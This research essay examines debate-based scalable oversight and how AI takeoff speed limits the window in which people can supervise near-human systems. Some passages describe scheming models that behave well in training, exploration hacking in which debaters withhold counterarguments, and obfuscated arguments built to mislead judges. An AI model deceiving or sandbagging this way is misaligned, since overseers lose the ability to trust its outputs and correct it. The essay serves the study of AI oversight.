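# How takeoff speed and deployment conditions affect the value of scalable oversight

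## Scalable oversight, debate, and what it means for research on them to have value

Scalable oversight is a family of methods that let people, usually with AI help, correctly judge the output of AI systems they could not judge alone. The best known is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, whose verdict serves as the training reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018), when all three worked at OpenAI, and researchers at Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have since taken it up. Related proposals include amplification and recursive reward modelling. Geoffrey Irving, now chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, said in a 2026 interview with the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours that, on his reading, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to keep very capable systems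 in check with some version of scalable oversight, together with character training and close monitoring.

These methods would have to work during takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. Nobody knows whether that transition will last years or months, or whether AI's abilities will improve in small steps or large jumps. Research that is useful in one of these futures may be worth little in another because of how the methods work and where they fail.

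### Rewarding what a judge approves

Developers train modern AI systems largely by reward. The system produces an answer, the answer is scored, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Software can score some kinds of work, such as proofs and code, using proof checkers and test suites. But no software can check a report on public policy this way, so a person, or a second model that imitates a person's scores, has to judge it. Training then pushes the system towards whatever the judge approves of, which is good work only as far as the judge can tell good work from bad.

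*Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of work at OpenAI in 2019, compares the situation to a layperson hiring a physicist and paying according to how good the answers look. Lazy and incorrect answers then earn as much as careful ones, provided they look right. *Writeup* also cites a simulated agent that learned the wrong movements because its evaluator watched a flat video clip, in which those movements looked right. Irving gives the example of a program for the board game Go that trains long enough against one weak opponent to pick up habits that beat that opponent but lose badly to a strong one. No one in these cases set out to deceive. Training produced behavior that the judge rewarded but the developer did not want, and a more capable system will find more such behavior.

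Irving and colleagues sort tasks by how hard they are to supervise. The easiest are tasks a person can demonstrate. Next are tasks a person cannot perform but can recognise when they are done well, such as a backflip by an oddly built robot. In harder tasks, an answer may have a flaw that the person would not notice but might understand if someone pointed it out. Since the alleged flaw may not be real, the person also needs a rebuttal to the criticism, and perhaps a rebuttal to that, and continuing this exchange produces a debate.

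### How a debate runs

"Debate" also refers to a technique for improving factual accuracy in which several models discuss a question and vote on the answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes this from debate before a judge, which is the kind that matters for oversight.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that has written a large set of changes to a program, where the question is whether the code is correct. Debater A, which wrote the code, says it is. Debater B, typically a copy of the same model, says it isn't and has to identify the fault. B claims that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input, and A defends the function by tracing through its steps. B disputes one step, a call to a library of ready-made code, saying that the library does not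 behave as A claims. A cites the library's documentation. B replies that the production environment, where the program will run, has a different version of the library from the one in the documentation. The judge can then look up the version. If B is right, A's defence fails, and the judge has found this out without reading the code.

A dishonest debater can be vague early on and decide later what it meant. Barnes and colleagues saw this so often in debates between people that they added cross-examination to the rules. Whenever a debater makes a statement, a copy of the debater is saved, and the opponent can question that copy later. The copy doesn't know how the debate has gone since. Suppose A, challenged about the library, says that it meant the production version all along. B can ask the copy saved when A first described what the function does which version it meant. If the copy names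 the other version, B quotes the contradiction to the judge. A can avoid this only by committing to every detail in advance, and then B can directly challenge the false one.

The judge names a winner, and the loser is penalized by as much as the winner is rewarded. Over many debates, the training algorithm reinforces whatever wins. A model that predicts human verdicts can judge most of these debates. Once deployed, the system can answer without an opponent, because the debates have already trained it. Oversight can also mean checking a model's answers during use to catch errors, and *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) treats this as a separate formulation of the problem. In either form, the hope, as the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes it, is that every answer people rely on traces back to something a human fully understood.

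All of this depends on the conjecture that, in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues call their central claim. They say that whether it holds in a given setting is an empirical question. The support they offer is theoretical. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below 2^30 (a little over a billion). Debater A states a total and how many of those primes lie in the lower half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must also be false, and debater B says which. A then splits that half in the same way. After thirty splits, the dispute is about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

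In general, a judge limited to quick (polynomial-time) computations can settle any problem in the class PSPACE by watching an optimally played debate. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who only checks one system's answers can settle only problems in NP, whose "yes" answers have short proofs that are quick to verify. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy and do not expect machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. The proof also gives the debaters unlimited computing power, so B always knows which half contains the falsehood, whereas a real B may not know.

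### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people about physics puzzles and repaired the rules as problems turned up. *Debate update* (2020) describes a problem they could not repair. A dishonest debater can often build an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument containing a fatal error that neither side can locate.

Their simplest example uses a huge number called RSA-2048. Fast tests show that it is a product of smaller primes, but nobody has found them. When asked whether it has any prime factors, the dishonest debater says there are none below some number X and none above X. Both debaters know that one of these claims must be false, but saying which one would amount to factoring the number, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time. So the honest debater has to guess. The dishonest debater then splits the chosen interval again, and this repeats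 until the interval is very narrow. The judge will almost certainly find no factor in it.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would succeed, since a judge could learn that factoring is hard and that an opponent's failure to find the error proves little. They worry instead about a method that seems to work for ordinary questions. A debater supports an answer with a sub-claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and would have about an even chance of being true if it were wrong, then defends the sub-claim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected a stock of false assumptions that can make almost anything look proven.

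The judge then has trouble telling honest arguments from dishonest ones. Honest arguments can also be long, with many steps that all have to hold, and an honest debater who reached the answer by trained intuition may be unable to show that the written-out version contains no error. Checking individual steps rarely helps, because almost all the steps in a dishonest argument are correct too. If the judge believes any argument in which the opponent cannot find an error, dishonest debaters win, but rejecting all such arguments would throw out many true ones. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a search to find a single error, or robust enough to stay correct unless it contains many errors.

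An earlier protocol by Brown-Cohen and others has the debaters write out the whole argument in steps that a human can check. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the human-checkable version of a computation can be so long that the AI could never produce it, even when the AI's own route to the answer is short. Debate therefore needs to examine only one branch of the argument, which lets obfuscation work.

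### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the second debater's job from finding the error to estimating how likely each part of the argument is to be true. The prover, A, breaks its claim into sub-claims, and the estimator, B, assigns each a probability. The prover picks one sub-claim for the next round and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. The prover then breaks that sub-claim down in turn, and the estimator assigns new probabilities. If these differ from the old one in the direction the prover named, the prover scores, with more points for a larger gap. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the estimator's new probabilities. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains, and later rounds carry more weight.

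Suppose a dishonest prover has split a false claim into ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator rates the main claim as false and assigns each sub-claim a one-in-ten chance of being false, which is consistent. The prover will most likely pick a true sub-claim, but it gains little because the estimator has already given that sub-claim a 90 per cent chance of being true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can always find probabilities that the prover cannot, on average, distinguish from the truth. Finding them takes computation comparable to the prover's, provided each round has only a few sub-claims.

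This defence can also be used against an honest prover. Suppose the prover's argument has a hundred steps, all true and all necessary. A stubborn estimator can claim that exactly one step is false, say it can't tell which, and give each step a 99 per cent probability of being true. The estimator is then completely wrong about the conclusion but only one percentage point off on each step, so the prover again has little to win. To the judge, this looks the same as the case with a hidden error.

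This is why the stability assumption is needed. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong. For the hundred-step argument, ρ is 100. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with the claim that most studies of a drug find it effective, when two thirds of them do. Overturning that majority would take fatal faults in a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, so ρ is 4. If the prover has no stable argument, a dishonest prover still loses on average, but an honest one can lose too, leaving people without a correct answer. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem caused by an earlier version's definition of stability.

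No one knows how many important questions have stable arguments. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) report a proof that such arguments exist wherever enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth, but they leave open how often people can find such evidence. In the discussion under their post, Beth Barnes praised the mathematics but said that the protocol does not solve the examples she had used to introduce the problem. Irving added there that the estimator has to know what the prover knows. The guarantee fails against a much stronger prover. In the 2026 interview, he said that the field still had no good solution and that other methods of scalable oversight would quite possibly meet the same obstacle once people can no longer reliably supervise the systems.

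*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor protocol in which the prover says which of its sub-claims are true. The opponent can then either show that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case the prover loses at once, or draw a sub-claim at random, with suitable weights, and pursue it. If the prover is lying, each draw has at least a 1/ρ chance of landing on a lie. With 99 sub-claims in each of five rounds, a full check would involve about 9.5 billion final questions, but at ρ = 4 the opponent has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching the lie in a single debate. The guarantee covers each question separately, whereas prover-estimator debate offers only an average over many, and honest play is the best strategy whatever the other side does. Yet Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on the same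 arguments if it treats human judgement as a black box, as all the theory of debate has done so far. Cleverer rules of the same general kind will therefore not remove the problem with arguments that are sensitive to small errors.

### What debate leaves open

Even if every verdict were correct, developers would have a reward they could trust but would not yet know what kind of system the training had produced. A scheming model behaves well during training or testing in order to pursue other goals later. It can argue honestly throughout training and earn the same reward as a well-intentioned model, so developers could not distinguish the two from the verdicts.

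In exploration hacking, a model avoids certain high-reward behaviour during training so that training does not reinforce it. In a debate, both debaters might withhold a strong counterargument to keep people from learning about it. The reward depends only on who wins, so if both withhold it, neither is at a disadvantage and the scores look normal.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, think that dealing with exploration hacking would do much to address scheming. If the reward is trustworthy, and there is evidence that the model is not passing up substantial amounts of it, then the model is probably optimising for the reward, and no one has to define scheming or look for it. They call such evidence an exploration guarantee and acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to get one. One of their ideas is to freeze the prover and keep training the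 estimator against it. If the prover's score stays high, that is some evidence that the prover had not been holding back. Even with an exploration guarantee, their larger safety argument covers only settings in which a few mistakes do little harm.

Julian Michael raises a different difficulty in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Even if a judge can accurately determine whether a system did what the user asked, the user may have meant something else, or may want something they would reject on reflection.

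### When research on oversight has value

An online discussion titled *Scalable oversight* separates the ambitious claim that debate is a plausible basis for solving alignment from the modest claim that it will work for long enough to help people find a solution. The writer thinks the ambitious claim is fairly clearly false because debate does nothing about a system's inner aims. The modest claim would be enough to make the research worthwhile, but whether it holds depends partly on timing.

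For oversight research to lower the risk of catastrophe, the methods have to be ready in time, they have to work on the systems that exist by then, and developers have to use them. It must also be the case that the methods would not have come about anyway. The value of the research is the product of these four factors:

value = P(ready in time) × P(work, if ready) × P(used, if they work) × share that would not have come about otherwise

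The factors multiply because the research has no value if any one of them fails. A sound protocol is useless if it arrives a year after the systems it was meant for, or if it arrives on time but nobody runs it.

A theorem alone does not make a method ready to use. Brown-Cohen and Irving say the biggest empirical question they leave open is how to design an actual training set-up for their protocol. Whether the methods then work depends on obfuscation, exploration hacking and the capability gap, which is the difference in ability between the system and whoever judges it. Irving expects the nature of supervision to change as systems pass human level, and all the evidence to date comes from below that point. He also thinks the training methods that work may be slower and more expensive than those that don't, and a company in a race may decline to use the ones that work.

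The last factor is counterfactual value, the part of a work's benefit that would not have come about without it. AI companies already do some oversight research because they need to train systems on tasks that are hard to check, so an outsider who duplicates it adds little. According to Irving, they do hardly any theory, so theoretical work is more likely to add something new. Research often only makes a method available sooner, and its counterfactual value is then the benefit of having the method months earlier. AI systems may also eventually do most alignment research themselves. Buhl and colleagues argue that progress made beforehand would still be valuable, partly because people who understand alignment better can better evaluate what the systems propose.

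The thesis to test is that scalable oversight research is most valuable in a gradual transition. On this view, a slow takeoff gives researchers time to finish, small increases in ability keep each new system close to the people and models that judge it, and developers who are not rushing can spend the extra time and resources that oversight requires. The same research would be worth little in a sudden or hurried transition. However, a slow takeoff also lowers the counterfactual value of independent research, because it gives companies time to develop the methods themselves. "Gradual" can also mean either that ability rises in small steps or that the transition takes a long time, and the first does not guarantee the second. Ability might rise in many small steps and still go from human level to far beyond it within a few months.

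## What takeoff speed means and what is known about it in 2026

Takeoff speed is how much calendar time the transition takes, and continuity is whether capability rises in small steps or large jumps. Generation time, the time one generation of AI takes to produce the next, connects the two.

Suppose AI must improve by ten equal steps to get from human level to far beyond it. If each generation advances one step and takes four months to build its successor, takeoff lasts forty months. If each generation still advances one step but builds its successor in two weeks, takeoff lasts twenty weeks. If each generation instead advances five steps in four months, takeoff lasts eight months, with only one intermediate system. Both faster takeoffs would give oversight researchers less time, but only the one with larger steps would also give them fewer intermediate systems to work on.

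### Calendar time and economic output

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* classifies takeoffs by how long they last. Fast ones take minutes to days, moderate ones months or years, and slow ones decades or centuries. In 2018 Paul Christiano, who helped invent debate as an oversight method, proposed an economic test. On this test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

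An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19 per cent a year, while the world economy now grows by about 3 per cent. A textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, therefore warns that this "slow" takeoff is by no means slow. It could easily fall within Bostrom's moderate range, so two people who expect the same future can disagree about whether to call the takeoff slow. Christiano expects a slow takeoff because he thinks people will build very powerful AI before they build incredibly powerful AI, and the weaker systems will already speed up growth a good deal. He thinks the stronger systems will probably come years after the weaker ones.

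But output can be a poor guide to how AI is progressing. The essay *a slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. If the AI part starts at a thousandth of world output and grows tenfold every year, while the rest grows by 3 per cent a year, total output rises from 100 to about 104 after one year, 116 after two, 209 after three and 1,112 after four. The AI part grows at a constant rate throughout, yet the first one-year doubling of total output begins early in the third year, when output is only about 19 per cent above where it started. No four-year doubling is complete by then, so takeoff is fast on Christiano's test. An AI system might also become able to do catastrophic harm while companies still used it for little, in which case output statistics would give no warning.

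Oversight researchers need to know how many months they will have with systems of a given ability. Economic growth is only an indirect measure of this.

### Continuity relative to inputs

Google DeepMind's approach to safety, described by Shah and colleagues in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), relies on the assumption that general AI capabilities rise fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, research effort and data, with no large jumps relative to these inputs. They call this approximate continuity. Because they don't expect ordinary scaling to suddenly produce an arbitrarily capable system, they can design safety methods that need not withstand one. Part of their evidence is that large jumps have been rare in the history of technology generally.

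The assumption is about inputs, not calendar time. If AI systems take over AI research, research effort could rise sharply and capability could rise with it, which might look like a jump when plotted by date. Shah and colleagues accept this possibility and point out that their assumption would still hold.

Even without such a change, the inputs grow quickly. In *From AGI to ASI*, another Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply the yearly growth in computing per dollar (1.5 times), hardware spending (2.5 times) and algorithmic efficiency (3 times) to get a roughly tenfold yearly rise in effective compute, which they call a conservative estimate. They do not know whether capability will rise in proportion to effective compute or much more slowly.

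Two invented cases show that a takeoff's calendar speed doesn't determine whether it is continuous. In the first, a company's AI researchers produce a slightly better successor every week for six months, and each improvement takes the usual amount of computing and research effort. This takeoff is fast but approximately continuous, and a safety team that needs three months to study a system is twelve generations behind when it finishes. In the second, AI progress stalls for four years, a new training method then lifts AI well past the best human experts in one run on the same hardware, and progress stalls again for five years. This takeoff is long but discontinuous, so researchers have years to prepare but no system to practise on that resembles the one they are preparing for.

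### The feedback loop in AI research

How long takeoff lasts depends heavily on what happens once AI systems do AI research themselves. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this could compress years of advances into months or less. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper concentrates on software because a company can use an improved model for research almost immediately, whereas better chips require years of manufacturing and construction.

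Let A stand for the quality of AI software and E for the amount of effective research labour. Chan and colleagues write the speed of improvement, leaving out limits on computing power and data, as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much additional labour speeds up research, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. After full automation, E grows in proportion to A, because an advance that halves the computing needed to run a model lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Substituting E = kA into the equation makes the percentage growth rate of A proportional to A^(λ−β).

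The outcome then depends on r, the returns to research effort, which is λ divided by β. If r is above 1, the growing workforce more than makes up for the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, and each doubling of software quality comes sooner than the last. If r is 1, the pace stays constant. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. With λ at 0.8 and β at 1, for example, it would take about 15 per cent longer.

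Chan and colleagues take their figures from Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data on three subfields of AI research and got central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. The averages across the subfields are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. With these values, each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the last. Software advances have recently doubled training efficiency about once every 4.5 months. Starting from that rate, nine doublings take roughly 17 months, after which progress is more than ten times as fast as today.

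The 17 months begin at full automation, which has not happened, but the calculation leaves out any immediate boost from the size of the new workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers alone could do the work of between 2 million and 200 million researchers, if expert-level models cost no more to run than current ones.

The evidence for r is thin. In two of the three subfields, the 90 per cent interval extends below 1, in one case down to 0.38. Ho and Whitfill measured labour by counting people who had published papers, and they studied a period in which computing power also grew rapidly, so they may have credited researchers with gains that came from more hardware. Estimates could also err in the other direction, since most omit improvements made after a model's initial training.

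A λ of 1.40 is also peculiar, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of research. Ord explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that economists' models usually cap λ at 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. That would still be a very fast takeoff, so the bigger worry about the forecast is whether r exceeds 1, and for how long. Eventually r must fall below 1, since software cannot improve without limit.

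Chan and colleagues discuss four frictions that could slow the loop. One is diminishing returns, the only friction that r measures. Another is the supply of computing power and data. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited evidence suggests that software alone could not cause an explosion, but nobody knows whether they have to. The supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present pace, but in mathematics and coding, models can make up for this by generating their own attempts and learning from the ones that succeed.

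Some research tasks may also prove hard to automate and delay the work that depends on them. Theoretical work suggests that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could overcome this, but there are no data on which tasks these would be or how much they would slow progress. Finally, some processes take time, such as frontier training runs, which can last three months or more.

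### Generation time

If every doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the last, infinitely many doublings fit into less than 19 months, which is absurd. Ord argues that this result comes from treating improvement as continuous. In reality, a company trains a model, the model helps to design its successor, and the company then has to train the successor before it can help with anything. The length of this cycle is the generation time.

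Ord proves that capability can grow to infinity by a finite date only if two conditions hold. Capability must grow without bound over successive generations, and generation times must shrink fast enough that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total. If the first generation takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, they all fit into two years. If the second instead takes half a year, the third a third of a year, the fourth a quarter and so on, the total grows without limit. If every generation takes at least some minimum time, even a minute, capability cannot become infinite by a finite date, however much each generation improves on the last.

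Ord thinks such a minimum very likely. A model can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but this changes only a small part of what makes it good at research, and the gains would probably run out soon. Better pretraining takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines would take decades. He therefore finds it plausible that research would accelerate while generation times fell, then settle into steady exponential growth at machine speed, and later level off.

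In the 17-month forecast, the third doubling takes about 2.6 months, which is already shorter than a long training run, and the ninth takes about two weeks. Developers might keep up by training models faster or by improving the same model repeatedly, as Chan and colleagues suggest. If they cannot, either progress must fall behind the forecast or each training run must deliver several doublings, which would make every new model a bigger jump from its predecessor. A long generation time therefore does not guarantee a gradual takeoff, because progress can be just as fast in calendar time but come in larger steps.

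Ord does not find his result reassuring about safety either. If automation merely made research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, each year would bring a decade of progress.

### Time horizons

The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It gives models tasks that people have also done and measures each task's length by how long people took. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes with a given probability, usually 50 per cent. According to Chan and colleagues, the time horizon initially doubled about every seven months and has doubled about every three months since 2024. If the recent trend continues, by mid-2028 AI systems will complete tasks that take an expert several months.

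METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays the main figures from a report in The Information: recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the doubling time is about 3.6 months. A constant doubling time, however short, means steady exponential growth, so the horizons show one acceleration, around 2024, and no clear sign of another since.

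Progress was much weaker on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and that its staff considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Scoring arguments is close to what a judge does in a debate, so this finding matters for any plan in which AI systems help people judge debates.

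Ord has a more basic objection to time horizons as a measure of takeoff. A model that made no mistakes on the kinds of task METR uses would have an infinite horizon, but it might still learn slowly from new experience, lack creativity, or be far less capable than another system. The horizon could therefore rise much faster than more general ability.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the trend with data from inside AI companies. He argues that benchmarks favour tasks that software can mark as passed or failed, while real work is messier. Between June and October 2026, the length of the research tasks that OpenAI's models completed in actual use with 80 per cent success grew far more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart had predicted. A few months of data from one company cannot establish a trend, but actual research tasks are closer than benchmarks to the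 work that would drive the feedback loop. The discrepancy is therefore a good reason not to treat the mid-2028 extrapolation as a forecast of when AI will do the research.

### Whether AI research is already speeding up

Anthropic has published the most striking automation figures. As Chan and colleagues report them, AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80 per cent in May 2026. Between March and August 2026, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent. These figures don't show how much faster the company's models improve as a result, since the remaining human work may limit the overall pace.

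Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes METR's attempt to measure the change in pace directly. METR's researchers had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff from August to October 2026 and published their findings on 5 November. On well-defined tasks, Anthropic's models now improve at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, although METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's own index of benchmarks gives an estimate of 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change. It attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but stresses how uncertain that share is.

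Anthropic's own published estimates had been lower. The technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model gave a speed-up of 1.7 times, and METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic had not released. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single step up at Claude Mythos and otherwise an unchanged pace. That interpretation is hard to sustain once the internal models are included. Whether progress looks sudden or continuous therefore depends partly on which models the observer knows about, and outsiders have the least complete information.

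Readers have to trust METR's judgement on this result because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look better by comparison. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion. It gave almost no weight to informal polls of Anthropic employees, who said that the latest model let them work up to twelve times as fast. Still, 1.9 times is a substantial change within a year, and even the bottom of METR's wide range is above 1.

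A faster pace need not keep getting faster. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would accelerate without any growth in human staff, computing power or other outside inputs, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The condition is

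return to research × gain in research effort per index point × 6.5 > 1

Models gain 6.5 index points when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7. Historical growth rates suggest a return to research of about 1, so one more index point must raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not established that AI tools made engineers any more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely an overestimate. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. On these numbers, the loop is too weak to sustain itself. METR's finding of a nearly doubled pace is compatible with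 this, because AI assistance can speed up research without making it keep accelerating.

The margin is small, though. The return to research has the same form as Chan and colleagues' r, and using values of 1.2 to 1.9 for it lowers the threshold to between 13 and 8 per cent. The two groups measure research effort differently, so their numbers are not interchangeable, but the conclusion depends on a quantity that nobody has measured well. Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per point is increasing. They cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute running AI coding tools grew a hundredfold in six months. Ord adds that measurements over a limited range cannot confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about what happens beyond that range.

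Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, progress is more likely to accelerate in narrow abilities than in all abilities at once. AI might improve quickly at tasks that software can check, including optimising algorithms, and more slowly at work where success is hard to define. The acceleration may be temporary if other parts of the process limit the gains from the algorithms that AI can optimise. But the feedback loop depends only on the abilities that improve algorithms, so the systems that people have to oversee could advance quickly while AI help with judging them lagged behind.

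## How long near-human systems can be supervised

A near-human system works at around expert level or moderately above it, so people with AI help can still plausibly judge what it produces. The oversight window starts when people judging alone begin to fail and ends when people with AI help fail too. Oversight methods are both needed and effective only during this window, so its length limits how much research on them can help.

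### The window in months

As an invented example, suppose unaided judging starts to fail on tasks that would take an expert 4 hours, and assisted judging on tasks that would take 1,000 hours, about half a working year. The second limit is 250 times the first, so the length of task that AI can do must double about eight times to go from one to the other.

| Time per doubling | Length of the window | Time added by quadrupling the upper edge |
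|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 56 months | 14 months |
| 4 months | 32 months | 8 months |
| 0.4 months (12 days) | about 3 months | about 24 days |

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) puts the doubling time since 2019 at roughly seven months, and recent estimates are closer to four. The last row assumes progress ten times as fast as the four-month pace. A method that raises the upper edge from 1,000 hours to 4,000 adds two doublings in every row. Equally good research would therefore extend supervision by 8 months at the four-month pace, but by only 24 days at the pace in the last row.

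These rows hold the pace constant. If the first doubling instead takes 4 months and each later one takes 76 per cent as long as the one before, the ratio in Chan and colleagues' forecast for AI software, the window lasts about 15 months. Quadrupling the upper edge again adds only about 24 days, because the two extra doublings come at the end, when progress is fastest. The first two doublings together take 7 months. If progress accelerates, getting a method ready at the start of the window can therefore matter much more than extending its reach at the end.

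According to METR's latest figures, the best models can complete tasks that take people about a working week. With the invented edges, these models would already have gone through more than three of the eight doublings, and the rest would take about 19 months at 4 months each. Nobody has measured either edge, so this is not a forecast.

Hours of expert work also mark the edges of the window only roughly, because they measure how hard a task is to do rather than how hard it is to check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a run of 98 actions over 22 minutes in which only two actions changed anything outside the system, by renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person. A judge who knew where to look could check that run quickly, but a short policy memo might take longer to check than to write. The window for policy advice could therefore close while the window for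 code was still open, and the window for mathematical proofs that software can verify may never close, provided people can read the theorem.

### Where unaided judging fails

People can lose track of AI work even when no single piece of it is too hard for them. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human reviewers long before its difficulty does. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes most of their new code. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore", and a colleague thought people had still been reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

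Remarks by a few employees are weak evidence about whole companies. Bodkin and colleagues add data from leading open-source AI projects, where the amount of code has grown while human review comments per line have fallen. The fall could be partly because the code needs fewer comments, but we would also expect it if reviewers were running out of time.

Relying on AI may also make reviewers less capable. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin on developers learning a new programming library. Using AI impaired the developers' understanding of the library and their ability to read and debug code, without making them significantly more efficient on average. If the same happens to reviewers, the lower edge of the window falls as systems improve, and the window opens sooner than tests on fresh, attentive experts would suggest.

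An early opening gives oversight research a longer window, but reviewers who lack time need different help from reviewers who lack expertise. Debate helps a person judge a difficult answer, but the person still has to spend time reading. The obvious remedy for having too much to review is to let models do most of the judging. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the danger of this using an economic model in which AI labour grows without limit while human oversight does not, so the share of work people can verify tends to zero. AI checkers can make the verified share appear stable, but if they have the same blind spots as the systems they check, more and more errors get through unnoticed.

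Companies could at least find out when they have entered the window. Bodkin and colleagues propose that staff explain selected pieces of their research to independent auditors without AI help, and that companies stop developing anything staff cannot explain until they can. They know of no frontier developer with such a rule. They also say that no one has documented a frontier company using a scalable oversight protocol in production, so companies may already be entering the window without using the relevant methods.

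### Where assisted judging fails

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on how much debate helps people. It reports five experiments with a total of 507 non-experts, who judged statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. Each person saw one true and one false statement, picked one, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. In a comparison where a single copy argued for one answer and the person could question it, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

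Having an opponent raised judges' accuracy on these questions from somewhat below the 50 per cent a coin toss would score to somewhat above it. A developer who trained a system on such verdicts would still reward the false statement about four times in ten. Panels of judges with weighted votes did better, rising from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent, but that is still a noisy signal.

Debate gave mixed results when models were the judges. It raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent and lowered that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, although the fall was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. For training, these results matter more than the human result, because a model would have to judge most debates in place of people. They also mean that the upper edge depends as much on the judge as on the method.

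Debate needs some gap in ability between the debaters and the judge to be useful, but too large a gap also causes problems. According to Carro and colleagues, other researchers have found that when debaters have no information that the judge lacks, debate helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites experiments with four games in which every oversight protocol succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger. That decline was gradual, and debate probably also becomes less reliable gradually as the gap widens, so the largest gap a developer allows depends on how many wrong verdicts the developer will accept.

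### What a longer window permits

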